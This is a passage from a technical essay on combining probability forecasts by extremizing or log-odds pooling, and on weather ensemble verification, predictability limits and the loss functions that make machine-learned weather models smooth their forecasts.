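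The other effect also applies to the median. A forecaster who knows she lacks some of the evidence should be less confident than if she had all of it. In Baron and colleagues' model, this caution multiplies her log-odds by a number c below 1. It may be exactly right for her, but the group has more evidence than she does. Setting a = 1/c removes the caution from the group's forecast.

They tested the idea on 80 two-option questions about international events, from the first year of a forecasting tournament with almost 2,000 participants. For each question, they split the participants by self-rated expertise, then found the value of a that gave the lowest Brier score.

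| Group and method | Best a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Non-experts, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Non-experts, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

As the model predicts, the mean needed more extremizing than the median, and non-experts' forecasts needed more than those of experts, who presumably had more of the evidence. The improvements are somewhat overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose the value of *a* using the same questions they scored. They also left out a question they thought was misleading. The average forecast on it was on the wrong side of 50%, and extremizing makes the score worse on questions like that.

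*Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) gives a fairer test, using 166 questions and more than 2,300 experts from the same research programme. It fitted each method on nine-tenths of the questions and scored it on the rest. The plain average had a Brier score of 0.102, against 0.091 for the beta-transformed average and 0.090 for a method that averages and extremizes log-odds. Both corrected methods scored better than the plain average but showed signs of overconfidence on the new questions.

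### Averaging log-odds

Instead of averaging probabilities and then extremizing, a forecaster can average the log-odds:

logit(p̂) = (a/n) Σ logit(pᵢ)

Here n is the number of forecasters and p̂ is the combined forecast. With a = 1 this is plain log-odds pooling, which gives more weight to very high and very low probabilities than ordinary averaging does. It also reduces the end-of-scale effect, because log-odds have no upper or lower limit. But it doesn't combine independent evidence by itself, so two people at 75% still average 75%. If everyone started at 50% and saw independent evidence, the right value of a is n, which adds up all the log-odds, whereas the right value is 1 if everyone saw the same evidence.

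Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, found that a formula of this kind beat several common methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, reports that the strength fitted in that study ranged from 1.16 to 3.92. These values are far smaller than the number of forecasters, which suggests that the forecasters shared most of their evidence.

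Log-odds pooling can also be the wrong choice. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts, one who gives an event a 10% chance and one who gives it 1%, when we don't know which to trust. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the probability is the ordinary average, 5.5%, whereas averaging the log-odds gives 3.2%.

### Extremizing away from the base rate

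Satopää and Ungar point out that moving a probability away from 50% can make it worse. In their example, it rains on 20% of days in a region, and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have seen something that makes rain more likely than usual, so the combined forecast should be above 30%. The usual formula with a = 2 lowers it to 15.5%. If b is the base rate, the corrected formula is

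logit(p̂) = logit(b) + a[m − logit(b)]

where m is the average of the forecasters' log-odds. If m corresponds to 30% and a is 2, this gives 42%. The difference matters most at long horizons, because this formula leaves the forecast alone if everyone gives the base rate.

Sevilla compared the two versions on 899 resolved yes/no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, giving recent forecasts more weight.

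| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.121 |
| Mean of log-odds | 0.116 |
| Log-odds extremized from 50%, fitted a = 1.55 | 0.111 |
| Log-odds extremized from 50%, a from theory | 0.111 |
| Log-odds extremized from the 36% base rate, a from theory | 0.106 |

Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived the theoretical value of a, which is about 1.73 for a large group. In a comment on Sevilla's post, one of them explains that this value gives the best worst-case result when an adversary decides, within certain limits, what each forecaster knows. It did as well as the value Sevilla fitted to the data, so the gain from extremizing is less likely to be only overfitting. The best result in the table is less certain, because Sevilla calculated the 36% base rate from the outcomes of the same questions. For a new kind of question, such as one about an AI capability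 that no system has yet shown, forecasters may not agree on a base rate.

### When forecasters share information

If the two people who forecast 75% had read the same report, the right answer would still be 75%. Extremizing it to 90% would raise the expected Brier score from 0.188 to 0.210, making the group's forecast worse than either person's own.

How far a group should extremize depends on how similar its members' forecasts are across many questions. Suppose there are n calibrated forecasters, whose forecasts all have the same variance, and each pair has correlation ρ. The line fitted to outcomes against their average then has slope

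n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the factor by which to stretch the average's distance from the base rate, measured in probability, not in log-odds.

| Correlation between forecasters | 2 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.50 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When the correlation is high, adding people hardly changes the result. This may be why the average forecast of superforecasters, the best forecasters in the tournaments, often needs little or no extremizing when they work in teams. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) reports this finding and suggests that their forecasts have already converged close to the best available one.

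The formula fails if the individual forecasters are overconfident. If everyone sees the same evidence and adds their own random errors, their forecasts may differ a lot, but the errors cancel out in a large group and the average doesn't need to be extremized. Disagreement is a reason to extremize only when it comes from different evidence. Baron and colleagues mention later data in which the best a was below 1, so the combined forecasts had to move towards 50%. They presume that the original judgments were much too extreme.

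On a single question, we also can't tell from the forecasters' agreement whether to use their average. The two people at 75% agree completely in both versions of the story, and we need to know what they read to choose between 75% and 90%.

### Does a longer horizon mean more shared information?

Whether forecasters share the same evidence can matter a lot when each of them knows very little. If 60 of 100 people give an event several years away a 55% chance and the other 40 give it 45%, the average is 51%. The combined evidence would support 98% if all of them started at 50% and each had an independent piece of evidence. But 51% would be about right if they had all read the same articles and differed only through random error.

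Forecasters probably have more information in common at long horizons. Years before an event, they often have little to go on except base rates and published trends, which are the same for everyone. People who forecast an AI benchmark five years ahead may all extend the same graph. Local knowledge and inside information tend to appear later. Baron and colleagues add that some uncertainty is irreducible because nobody has the information that would remove it, and that this uncertainty usually shrinks as the date approaches. A forecaster who knows that nobody has the missing information has less reason to moderate her forecast, so her group's average needs less extremizing.

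But forecasters could also have more information in common towards the end. Shortly before an election result or a product launch, they may all be reading the same news, whereas their earlier forecasts drew on different historical comparisons and theories. Different theories aren't necessarily independent evidence, though. If only one of two theories of AI progress can be right, the ordinary average is the better way to combine their forecasts.

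The tournament data give only a hint. *Probability aggregation in time-series* reports scores separately for questions that stayed open for different lengths of time:

| Time open | Questions | Plain average | Beta-transformed average | Extremized log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days or fewer | 36 | 0.080 | 0.057 | 0.064 |
| 31 to 59 days | 32 | 0.123 | 0.121 | 0.120 |
| 60 days or more | 98 | 0.103 | 0.093 | 0.090 |

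The corrections helped most on the shortest questions, which fits the idea that extremizing should be weaker at long horizons. But the short questions were also easier, and even overconfident forecasts score well on easy questions. Each score also averages over every day that a question was open, so the scores for the longest questions include forecasts made in the final week. And two months is short compared with the horizons of many AI forecasts.

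The paper's model uses the same strength of correction throughout a question's life. The paper suggests that disagreement should fall as the end approaches, but leaves this for later work. Even a clear fall in disagreement wouldn't show that people share more information, since they could also be making fewer random errors. A better test would follow the same people on the same questions and compare both the best-fitting a and the correlation between their forecasts across several lead times. Evidence that prediction market prices are too moderate far ahead can't replace this test, because prices can be too moderate for reasons unrelated to averaging.

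## Weather verification: ensembles and the return to climatology

Weather forecasts are the cleanest test of the theory. A forecasting centre predicts the same atmosphere every day at the same lead times and learns the outcome within about two weeks, whereas a five-year forecast of AI progress takes five years to check. In one year the centre can compare 365 five-day forecasts with 365 ten-day forecasts for the same places. Long records also provide a climatology to compare the forecasts with.

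### From observations to an ensemble

A weather forecast starts from the analysis, an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere that combines new observations with a recent short forecast. A computer model then uses the equations of physics to move that state forward in small time steps. ECMWF's main model divides the atmosphere into 137 levels, with grid points about 9 km apart. It represents smaller things, such as a single thundercloud, only through approximate formulas.

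The analysis is never exactly right, because measurements contain errors and gaps, and the model is also imperfect. ECMWF's ensemble therefore varies the starting state slightly from run to run and makes random changes to the model's approximate formulas. According to ECMWF (2025), a summary of its forecasting systems, the main ensemble has 50 such runs, starts four times a day and forecasts 15 days ahead. A 100-run ensemble on a coarser grid starts once a day and forecasts 46 days ahead.

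### How errors grow and level off

The runs start almost identical and then drift apart. Richardson (2024), in *Evaluating the consistency of ensemble forecasts*, describes a simple model of this growth, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz introduced in 1982 and Dalcher and Kalnay extended in 1987. It can be written as

dE/dt = (αE + S)(1 − E/E∞)

E is the average squared error of a single run, α is the growth rate of small errors, and S is the rate at which faults in the model add new error. E∞ is the saturation level, the average squared difference between two randomly chosen states of the atmosphere. While E is small, the last factor is close to 1 and errors grow exponentially, but growth stops as E approaches E∞.

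Suppose the model is perfect, so S is zero, and the typical error (the square root of E) starts at 1% of its saturation level and at first doubles every 1.5 days. After ten days the squared error reaches half of E∞, the same squared error as a forecast of climatology. If the starting error were ten times smaller, the error would reach that level after 15 days. This gain is similar to a 2019 estimate by Zhang and colleagues, who found, according to Richardson, that a tenfold reduction in today's starting errors could extend the limit for single forecasts by up to five days.

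In 1969 Lorenz argued that there is a final limit to how far ahead weather can be forecast, whereas by this formula each further tenfold reduction in the starting error would add another five days. Very small errors sit in small-scale features such as thunderclouds, where they double much faster, and then spread to larger weather systems. If each tenfold reduction added half as much time as the one before, starting with five days, then no improvement in measurement could add more than ten days. Meteorologists call this limit the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary sensitivity to the starting state.

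### One run, the mean of many, and the spread

A single run should produce realistic weather at every lead time, with storms as deep and as frequent on day 14 as on day 1. The storms will be in the wrong places by then, but the run's forecast activity, the standard deviation of its departures from climatology, should still match the atmosphere's. The ensemble mean should flatten towards climatology, because averaging runs that disagree about a storm's position blurs the storm. The predictive spread should grow until it matches the spread of climatology.

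In a reliable ensemble, the real outcome behaves like one more run. Let ρ be the correlation between two runs, or between a run and the outcome, after removing the seasonal cycle, and set the long-run variance of the weather to 1. The runs then share a predictable part with variance ρ, and each adds an unpredictable part with variance 1 − ρ. For a large ensemble this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Variance of single runs | Variance of the ensemble mean | Squared spread | Squared error of the mean | Squared error of a single run |
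|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Climatology always has a squared error of 1. When ρ falls to 0.5, a single run is no better than climatology, but the ensemble mean still has a squared error of only 0.5. If Jewson's Heathrow ensemble was reliable, it reached this point at eight to ten days, when its mean and its spread had roughly equal standard deviations.

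Weather centres usually report ρ as the anomaly correlation, the correlation between forecast and actual departures from climatology. A common threshold for useful skill is 0.6. At that level, a single run with realistic variability has a squared error of 0.8, only a little better than climatology.

A case in ECMWF's user guide shows why forecasters shouldn't take the details of one run literally. On 14 August 2010, a run predicted a south-westerly gale over the British Isles six days later. The next two runs showed weaker winds, and then the stronger circulation returned. All the runs had a low near Ireland and high pressure over central Europe, which would have justified a forecast of windy, unsettled weather but not of a gale. Larger features generally last longer and can be predicted further ahead. An older version of the guide gives limits of about two days for fronts, four for cyclones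 and eight for the long waves that circle the planet.

A forecaster who looks only at the ensemble mean can miss a gale that appears in a fifth of the runs, so ECMWF recommends showing the mean with the spread or with the probabilities of particular events.

### Checking whether the spread is right

If the outcome behaves like another run, the error of the ensemble mean should match the spread on average. The spread–skill ratio is the spread divided by that error, with a small correction because a mean of 50 runs is slightly less accurate than a mean of infinitely many. A ratio below 1 means the ensemble is under-dispersed, or too narrow.

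Suppose an ensemble's temperature forecasts have a spread of 1.5°C, but the error of the ensemble mean is typically 2°C. The ratio of spread to error is 0.75. If both the forecasts and the errors follow bell curves, the ensemble's 90% ranges contain only 78% of outcomes.

A rank histogram shows the same fault without requiring a bell curve. The 50 forecast temperatures, sorted from lowest to highest, leave 51 slots for the outcome: below all of them, between two neighbours, or above all of them. Over many days, a calibrated ensemble puts about 2% of outcomes in each slot, so the histogram is flat. If the ensemble is too narrow, too many outcomes fall outside it and the histogram is U-shaped. In the example, about 11% of outcomes would fall in the two outer slots together, instead of 4%. A dome means the ensemble is too wide, and a slope means its forecasts are too high or too low on average.

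For yes/no events, such as a temperature below freezing, a reliability diagram plots how often the event happened against its forecast probability. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. The narrow ensemble in the example would give a line that is too flat, because events given a 90% chance happen only 83% of the time and events given a 10% chance happen 17% of the time. The diagram often comes with a histogram of how frequently the centre issued each probability. At short lead times many forecasts are near 0% or 100%, while at long lead times even calibrated forecasts should cluster around the base rate.

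The ratio can be 1 even when the spread is wrong every day, because spreads that are too large can offset spreads that are too small. For example, an ensemble's spread might be 2°C every day while its errors are typically 1°C in settled weather and 2.6°C in stormy weather. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* by sorting forecasts by spread and measuring the average error in each group. The spread was only a moderate guide to where errors would be large one day ahead, but at six days it generally captured how errors varied between places and times.

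An ensemble can also be too narrow in one type of situation. When a trough of low pressure lies over the Rockies and conditions further east favour thunderstorms, forecasts for Europe six days later are unusually uncertain. According to Richardson, a 2018 study by Rodwell and colleagues found that ECMWF's ensemble spread grew too slowly near the North American jet stream in these cases. A correction based on the average of all days would miss most of this shortfall.

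Comparing successive forecasts for the same date can also reveal too little spread. Richardson imagines a tropical storm that heads for Texas or Louisiana in Monday's ensemble and for the eastern Gulf coast in Tuesday's. New observations should normally rule out some of Monday's possibilities, not add a new one. If such jumps happen often, the earlier ensembles were too narrow.

Apparent under-dispersion can also come from the measurements. A model with a 20 km grid forecasts average rainfall over 400 square kilometres, while a rain gauge measures one spot. A thunderstorm can soak the gauge and leave most of the grid square dry. The forecast can be right about the average and still look too narrow when compared with the gauge.

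### How operational forecasts perform

Haiden and colleagues report that in the winter of 2024–25 the spread of ECMWF's ensemble matched its error very well for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, which is about 5.5 km up and describes the large-scale flow. For temperature about 1.5 km up, the spread was too small, and more so than in earlier years.

*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) evaluated a research ensemble that uses machine learning to go directly from observations to forecasts. Across six common weather quantities, the ensemble's spread–skill ratios were only 0.43 to 0.68 at the start of the forecast, but 0.91 to 1.10 one day ahead. Averaged over the first ten days, the ratio was 0.92 for surface temperature and 0.96 to 0.97 for the other five. On day 10, between 4.6% and 5.2% of outcomes fell in the two outer slots of the rank histogram, compared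 with 4% for a calibrated ensemble.

ECMWF's machine-learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, became operational in July 2025. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that ECMWF's machine-learned forecasts typically have errors 5–15% lower than its physics-based ones in the medium range. For winds at 500 hPa, *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) found that AIFS ENS had far too much spread at short lead times. The excess faded, and beyond about day 10 the ratio of spread to error was closer to 1 for AIFS ENS than for the physics-based ensemble.

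How long a forecast stays better than climatology depends on the quantity being forecast and on how the forecaster processes the model's output. For wind speed, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that ECMWF's physics-based and machine-learned ensembles were both significantly better than climatology up to day 11 after statistical correction. Without correction, both were worse than climatology at short lead times, when they should have been most accurate. The deficit was much smaller for the median forecast than for the whole distribution, so much of it probably came from the spread.

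Getting the spread right takes repeated tuning. An upgrade in November 2024 changed how ECMWF randomly varies its approximate formulas. In northern winter, it improved the CRPS for surface temperature by 11% one day ahead and 2% ten days ahead, and for surface wind by 12% and 6%. But the larger spread in wind also produced some rather extreme individual runs, and the next upgrade, in 2026, narrowed the range of these random changes again. The ensemble for tropical cyclone positions went from slightly too narrow to slightly too wide.

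The range of useful weather forecasts has grown over the decades. In a 2015 review, Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet put the gain at about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast became as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Large errors have also become rarer. The share of surface temperature forecasts with a CRPS above 5°C, which Haiden and colleagues count as a large error, fell from about 7% to 3% in 20 years.

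Forecast skill changes from year to year partly because the weather is easier to predict in some years than in others. ECMWF therefore compares its results with forecasts from ERA5, a system that uses a fixed, older version of the model. When the skill of ECMWF's single-run rain forecasts began to fall in 2022, the skill of the ERA5 forecasts fell too, which suggests that the weather had become harder to predict.

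### Beyond two weeks

After two weeks, forecasts can't predict most daily details, but averages over a week or a season can still be partly predictable because the ocean changes slowly. ECMWF's week-2 forecasts of unusually warm or cold weeks have improved. For weeks 3 and 4, its member states' advisers saw no statistically robust improvement in skill at predicting warm summer weeks and cold winter weeks.

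Seasonal forecasts can therefore move away from climatology when ocean conditions justify it, though they can move too far. In May 2024, ECMWF's seasonal system predicted 23 Atlantic tropical storms, give or take 4, against a long-run average of about 13. There were 18, so the forecast and the average both missed by about 5. For the South Indian Ocean, it predicted 8, give or take 2, and there were 13. Both counts fell outside the stated ranges, but two seasons are too few to show that the ranges are too narrow in general.

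Climatology also changes. Most of the recent months in Europe have been warmer than the reference period, and the seasonal forecasts predicted this because of global warming. A forecaster who returns to an old average at long range will tend to forecast temperatures that are too low.

### Could forecasts reach a month ahead?

The idea of a two-week limit goes back to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues. They found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere, and extrapolated the limit from that rate. Later simulations gave somewhat longer limits. When researchers ran detailed models twice from nearly identical states, the differences between the runs levelled off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. A 2015 study of ensembles found skill up to about 23 days.

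Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, argue that the limit may be much further away. They used GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model that let them calculate how each number in the starting state affects the later error. They ran a forecast from ERA5's estimate of past weather, compared it with what happened, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. They fitted two days of weather at first, then gradually extended the window to 14 days.

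They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. Ten days ahead, the adjustments reduced the squared error by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the window to 32 days, and the anomaly correlation of those forecasts stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days. For most quantities the forecasts stayed about as active as the real atmosphere, so smoother maps don't explain the result.

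Each adjustment required knowing the weather that followed, so these were not real forecasts. Vonich and Hakim also tried adding the average of all the adjustments to every starting state. This reduced the error by only 1–2%, so almost all of the gain came from fitting each case with hindsight.

The adjustments may have corrected GraphCast's faults rather than errors in the starting state. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to another machine-learned model, Pangu-Weather. At four days ahead, the adjustments reduced Pangu-Weather's squared error by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather cannot use all of the information in the adjustments, so the comparison somewhat understates their benefit, but it suggests that a large part of the gain was specific to GraphCast.

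Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), supports this. They kept the starting states fixed and made small changes to GraphCast itself, again fitted to the later weather. The forecasts improved by a similar amount. Many mixtures of the two corrections also worked, so we can't tell from a lower error whether the starting state or the model was at fault.

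They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average error reductions from 64% to 10%. The starting states may now be closer to the truth, but Pangu-Weather's improvement is no longer independent evidence of that, because the procedure selected changes that improved its forecasts of the same days.

Machine-learned weather models may also be unable to show how predictable the atmosphere is. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that very small errors grow much more slowly in these models than in physics-based ones, so the models lack the real butterfly effect. They trace this to training data that leave out small and fast features. In a simplified system with 8 slow and 256 fast variables, they trained some networks on widely spaced snapshots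 of the slow variables alone. Errors grew about eight times more slowly in these networks than in the true system, yet the networks predicted the slow variables better than networks trained on the full data.

Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time had useful skill for 9.3 days. The version that moves one hour at a time had useful skill for only 2.0 days, but its errors grew more like those of a physics-based model. It takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, so accumulated errors could explain part of its poor skill.

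Vonich and Hakim think the slow growth may mean that small-scale errors only weakly affect large-scale weather. Their adjusted forecasts followed the real atmosphere for weeks, not just another run of the same model, and they argue that no starting state should make this possible if the two-week limit were absolute. But they fitted roughly ten million numbers in each starting state to weather that had already happened. The experiment shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month from a suitable start, but not that anyone could have identified that start beforehand.

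For now, a forecast for 25 days ahead should stay close to climatology, because its spread has to cover the outcomes of all the starting states that today's observations allow. Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Long-Range Distillation* that in one machine-learned climate model even large differences between starting states grew too slowly. An ensemble from such a model can be too narrow even when its starting states correctly represent the uncertainty in the observations, so forecasters may have to make the starting states differ more than the observations justify.

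## Weather models trained on data: smoothing and how it was reduced

A machine-learned weather model trains on decades of past weather. Training compares the model's forecasts with what happened and adjusts the model to lower a score called the loss. Researchers can change the loss while keeping the network and the data the same, so they can use these models to see how a scoring rule affects the variation in forecasts.

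Most of the first successful models were trained to minimize the average squared error or something close to it, and their maps became smoother as the lead time grew. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) compared ten models with very different designs. They found that every design trained on squared error lost small-scale detail, and they conclude that the loss function, the training method and the data now matter more than the design of the network.

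### Why squared error favours faint maps

Suppose a quantity has mean 0 and variance 1, such as the temperature's departure from climatology, measured in standard deviations. A forecast of it also averages 0, has standard deviation s and has correlation r with the outcome. Its average squared error is the variance of the forecast plus the variance of the outcome, minus twice their covariance, which is rs:

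error = 1 + s² − 2rs

For a given r, the error is lowest when s = r, where it equals 1 − r². *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to explain why training on squared error produces smooth maps. As r falls towards zero at long lead times, the forecast with the lowest error approaches climatology.

| Correlation r | Error if s = r | Error if s = 1 |
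|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.40 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The extra error from keeping full variability is (1 − r)², which is tiny at one day and large at ten.

A network can do better than fading a realistic map. When r is 0.5, fading lowers the error of a single run from 1 to 0.75, but the mean of a reliable ensemble has an error of only 0.5, because averaging also raises the correlation with the outcome. A network trained to minimize squared error on many similar situations that developed differently can learn to forecast something close to this mean in a single pass.

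### A storm in the wrong place

Suppose a storm will hit one of ten equally likely grid squares and raise the wind there by 10 m/s. A map that puts the storm in one square has a 90% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, it has a squared error of 100 in the square where it predicted the storm and another 100 in the square the storm hit. Meteorologists call this the double penalty.

| Map | Expected squared error, added over the ten squares |
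|---|---|
| 10 m/s in one square | 180 |
| No extra wind anywhere | 100 |
| 1 m/s in every square | 90 |

The last map is the average of the ten possible outcomes. It has the best score, but nobody looking at it would expect a storm.

Small features vanish first because their positions are harder to predict. Subich and colleagues split each map into waves of different lengths, as a sound can be split into frequencies, and the formula above applies to each wavelength separately. Five days ahead, a forecast may still have the long waves around the planet roughly right but put the fronts in the wrong places. The best-scoring map therefore keeps most of the long waves and loses most of the fronts.

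The same thing happens during training. In a coarse version of GraphCast, the network quickly learned to weaken waves about 400 km long, then partly restored them as it learned to predict them. The full version has grid points about 28 km apart, but its five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the energy (the squared amplitude) in waves 1,250 km long, and more in shorter ones. Its forecast of the winter storm Eunice in February 2022, made three and a half days ahead, was too weak and too smooth.

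### Measured forecast activity

Wijnands, Van Ginderachter and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of stretched-grid and limited-area modelling for data-driven regional weather forecasting*, measured how training for longer lead times affects forecast activity. They built models for Europe with grid points 5.5 km apart and first trained them to forecast six hours ahead. They then used rollout training, in which each model takes its own output as its next input and the loss averages the errors over up to 12 steps (72 hours).

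Rollout training typically improved the later forecast steps and made the first one slightly worse. It also clearly lowered forecast activity for all variables in both designs that Wijnands and colleagues compared. This follows from the formula, because r is close to 1 at six hours and lowering activity barely improves the score, but at 72 hours r is lower and a less active forecast scores better.

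In *Learning to Advect*, Pereira, Gaudreault and colleagues (2026) compared several global models with their own, PARADIS, which includes a component that moves weather features along learned paths. Beyond about day five, the activity of FuXi and Baguan fell well below the real atmosphere's for several variables, while that of PARADIS stayed much closer. Pangu-Weather was also fairly stable, perhaps because it combines models trained for different time steps and so needs fewer steps to reach day ten.

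The table gives their typical errors in 2020 for the 500 hPa surface, in units of geopotential (dividing by 9.8 gives metres of height).

| Forecast | Error at 5 days | Error at 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Baguan | 275 | 628 |
| FuXi | 280 | 634 |
| PARADIS | 272 | 748 |
| Pangu-Weather | 296 | 781 |
| Climatology | 823 | 823 |
| One run of GenCast, an ensemble model | 355 | 843 |

PARADIS had the smallest error at five days, but at ten days Baguan and FuXi, the two models whose forecasts were smoothed the most, had much smaller errors. Some of their lead may be real skill, but some of it comes from leaving out weather features whose positions they can't predict.

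The GenCast run has realistic detail and does slightly worse than climatology. But if GenCast's ensemble is reliable, its mean would have half the squared error of a single run. Its typical error would then be about 843/√2, or 596, which is lower than Baguan's. The ensemble mean is a fairer comparison for a smoothed forecast than a single run is, since the mean and the smoothed forecast both approximate an average of the possible outcomes.

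Pereira and colleagues credit PARADIS's design with reducing the smoothing. PARADIS kept more small-scale variation than GraphCast, and its small-scale features also matched the real weather better, so the extra detail was not just noise. But PARADIS was also trained with a different loss, which is linear for small errors and quadratic for large ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the design from that of the training.

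### Changing the loss for a single forecast

Subich and colleagues ran a cleaner test by retraining GraphCast with a new loss. They started by rewriting the squared error as two terms:

1 + s² − 2rs = (1 − s)² + 2s(1 − r)

The first term is zero when the forecast has the right amplitude. The second depends on how badly the features match, but it also shrinks as s gets smaller, which is why fading pays. Their modified loss removes this advantage:

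(1 − s)² + 2 max(1, s²)(1 − r)

If the correlation r is 0.6, reducing the amplitude from s = 1 to s = 0.6 lowers the ordinary squared error from 0.80 to 0.64 but raises the modified loss from 0.80 to 0.96. The modified loss is lowest at s = 1, however low the correlation. Subich and colleagues apply the formula to each wavelength separately, because a model could otherwise make up for missing small features by exaggerating large ones.

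The retraining took about 26 GPU-days, whereas training a similar model from scratch takes roughly a GPU-year. Subich and colleagues report that the model's effective resolution, the smallest scale at which its maps are realistic, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures use different definitions. The 1,250 km figure is the wavelength at which the old model has lost a quarter of the energy, and the 160 km figure is the wavelength below which the new model's long forecasts contain too much energy.

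The retrained model forecast the strength of hurricanes better than the original. Five days ahead, both versions placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its actual position in September 2022, but the original made it unrealistically weak. Across the tropical cyclones of that summer, the two versions had equal position errors. The original's storms became weaker relative to the observed ones as the lead time grew, while the retrained model's storms were about as strong as those in the weather analyses it had learned from.

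Subich and colleagues also combined nine forecasts for the same moment, each started 12 hours after the last. With the new loss, the CRPS of this ensemble fell. The error of its mean hardly changed, but its spread moved closer to that error. A single retrained forecast still gives no probabilities, and its squared error must be higher than the smoothed forecast's unless its correlation with the weather improves.

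### Ensembles made from random noise

Smoothing can also make an ensemble too narrow. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, explain that it reduces the differences between runs, which makes the forecast probabilities unreliable. But Subich and colleagues describe a 2024 ensemble by Mahesh and colleagues, built from 29 separately trained networks, that was well calibrated even though every run was too smooth. A forecaster still could not use a run from such an ensemble as a realistic example of a possible storm.

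GenCast, from Google DeepMind, produces realistic runs by a method called diffusion. It starts from random noise and refines it in several passes into one possible state of the atmosphere 12 hours later. It repeats this process until day 15, and different noise gives a different run. Its training also uses squared error, but the network learns to remove noise from a map. In a forecast, each pass builds on details from earlier passes, so the result is one possible outcome instead of an average of them all.

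Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023) report that GenCast was more skilful than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets and produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes. Diffusion makes each forecast map more realistic and improves the distribution of forecasts. A single run used as a best guess has about twice the squared error of the ensemble mean, but users can still average the runs when they want the lowest error. The method needs more computing than a model that produces each step in a single pass.

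### Training on the CRPS

The CRPS makes it possible to train an ensemble directly. For an ensemble, it equals the average distance between the runs and the outcome, minus half the average distance between the runs. Differences between the runs therefore offset some of the penalty for missing the outcome.

Suppose the wind at some place will be either 0 or 10 m/s above normal, with equal chances. Two runs that both forecast 5 always get a CRPS of 5. If each run instead forecasts 0 or 10 at random, the average CRPS is 2.5, the lowest possible. Squared error favors the forecast of 5, which scores 25, over a random forecast of 0 or 10, which averages 50.

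ECMWF used this score to train the model behind AIFS ENS. In *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024), each run receives its own random noise, which the network learns to turn into realistic differences between forecasts. The higher-resolution version was trained with only two runs at a time. With the usual correction for ensemble size, if one of the two matches the outcome exactly, the other can take any value without affecting the score. The training score was therefore a mixture of 95% corrected and 5% uncorrected CRPS.

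Ten days ahead, the new ensemble's runs still looked like real weather, while maps from the version of AIFS trained on squared error had lost much of their detail. For most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere, the new ensemble scored 5–20% better than the physics-based ensemble, and its mean also had a lower error. Training took about seven days on 128 GPUs, and a 15-day run then took about four minutes on a single, less powerful GPU.

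The excess spread of AIFS ENS at short lead times probably comes from its starting states. The physics-based ensemble uses the same states, and ECMWF enlarged the differences between them to make that ensemble reliable. AIFS ENS has smaller errors, so it may not need the enlargement, and first tests with revised starting states gave a better match between spread and error.

ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, a guide for forecasters, describes the runs' overall activity as similar to that of the physics-based model. However, it warns that some extreme events, such as windstorms, are weaker than in the physics-based ensemble.

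### Too much small-scale detail

The CRPS doesn't reward smoothing, but applying it to one grid point at a time doesn't prevent forecasts from having too much small-scale variation. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) showed this with simulated waves in random positions, where the forecasts had a different wavelength from the outcome. Changing the forecasts' wavelength didn't change the CRPS, because the range of values at any single point stayed the same.

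In real forecasts, the point-by-point loss left too much small-scale variation, which made the contour lines on pressure maps wiggly. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel split each map into a smoothed version and the remaining detail, and applied the CRPS to both. This made the maps more realistic, barely changed the scores, and required little extra computation.

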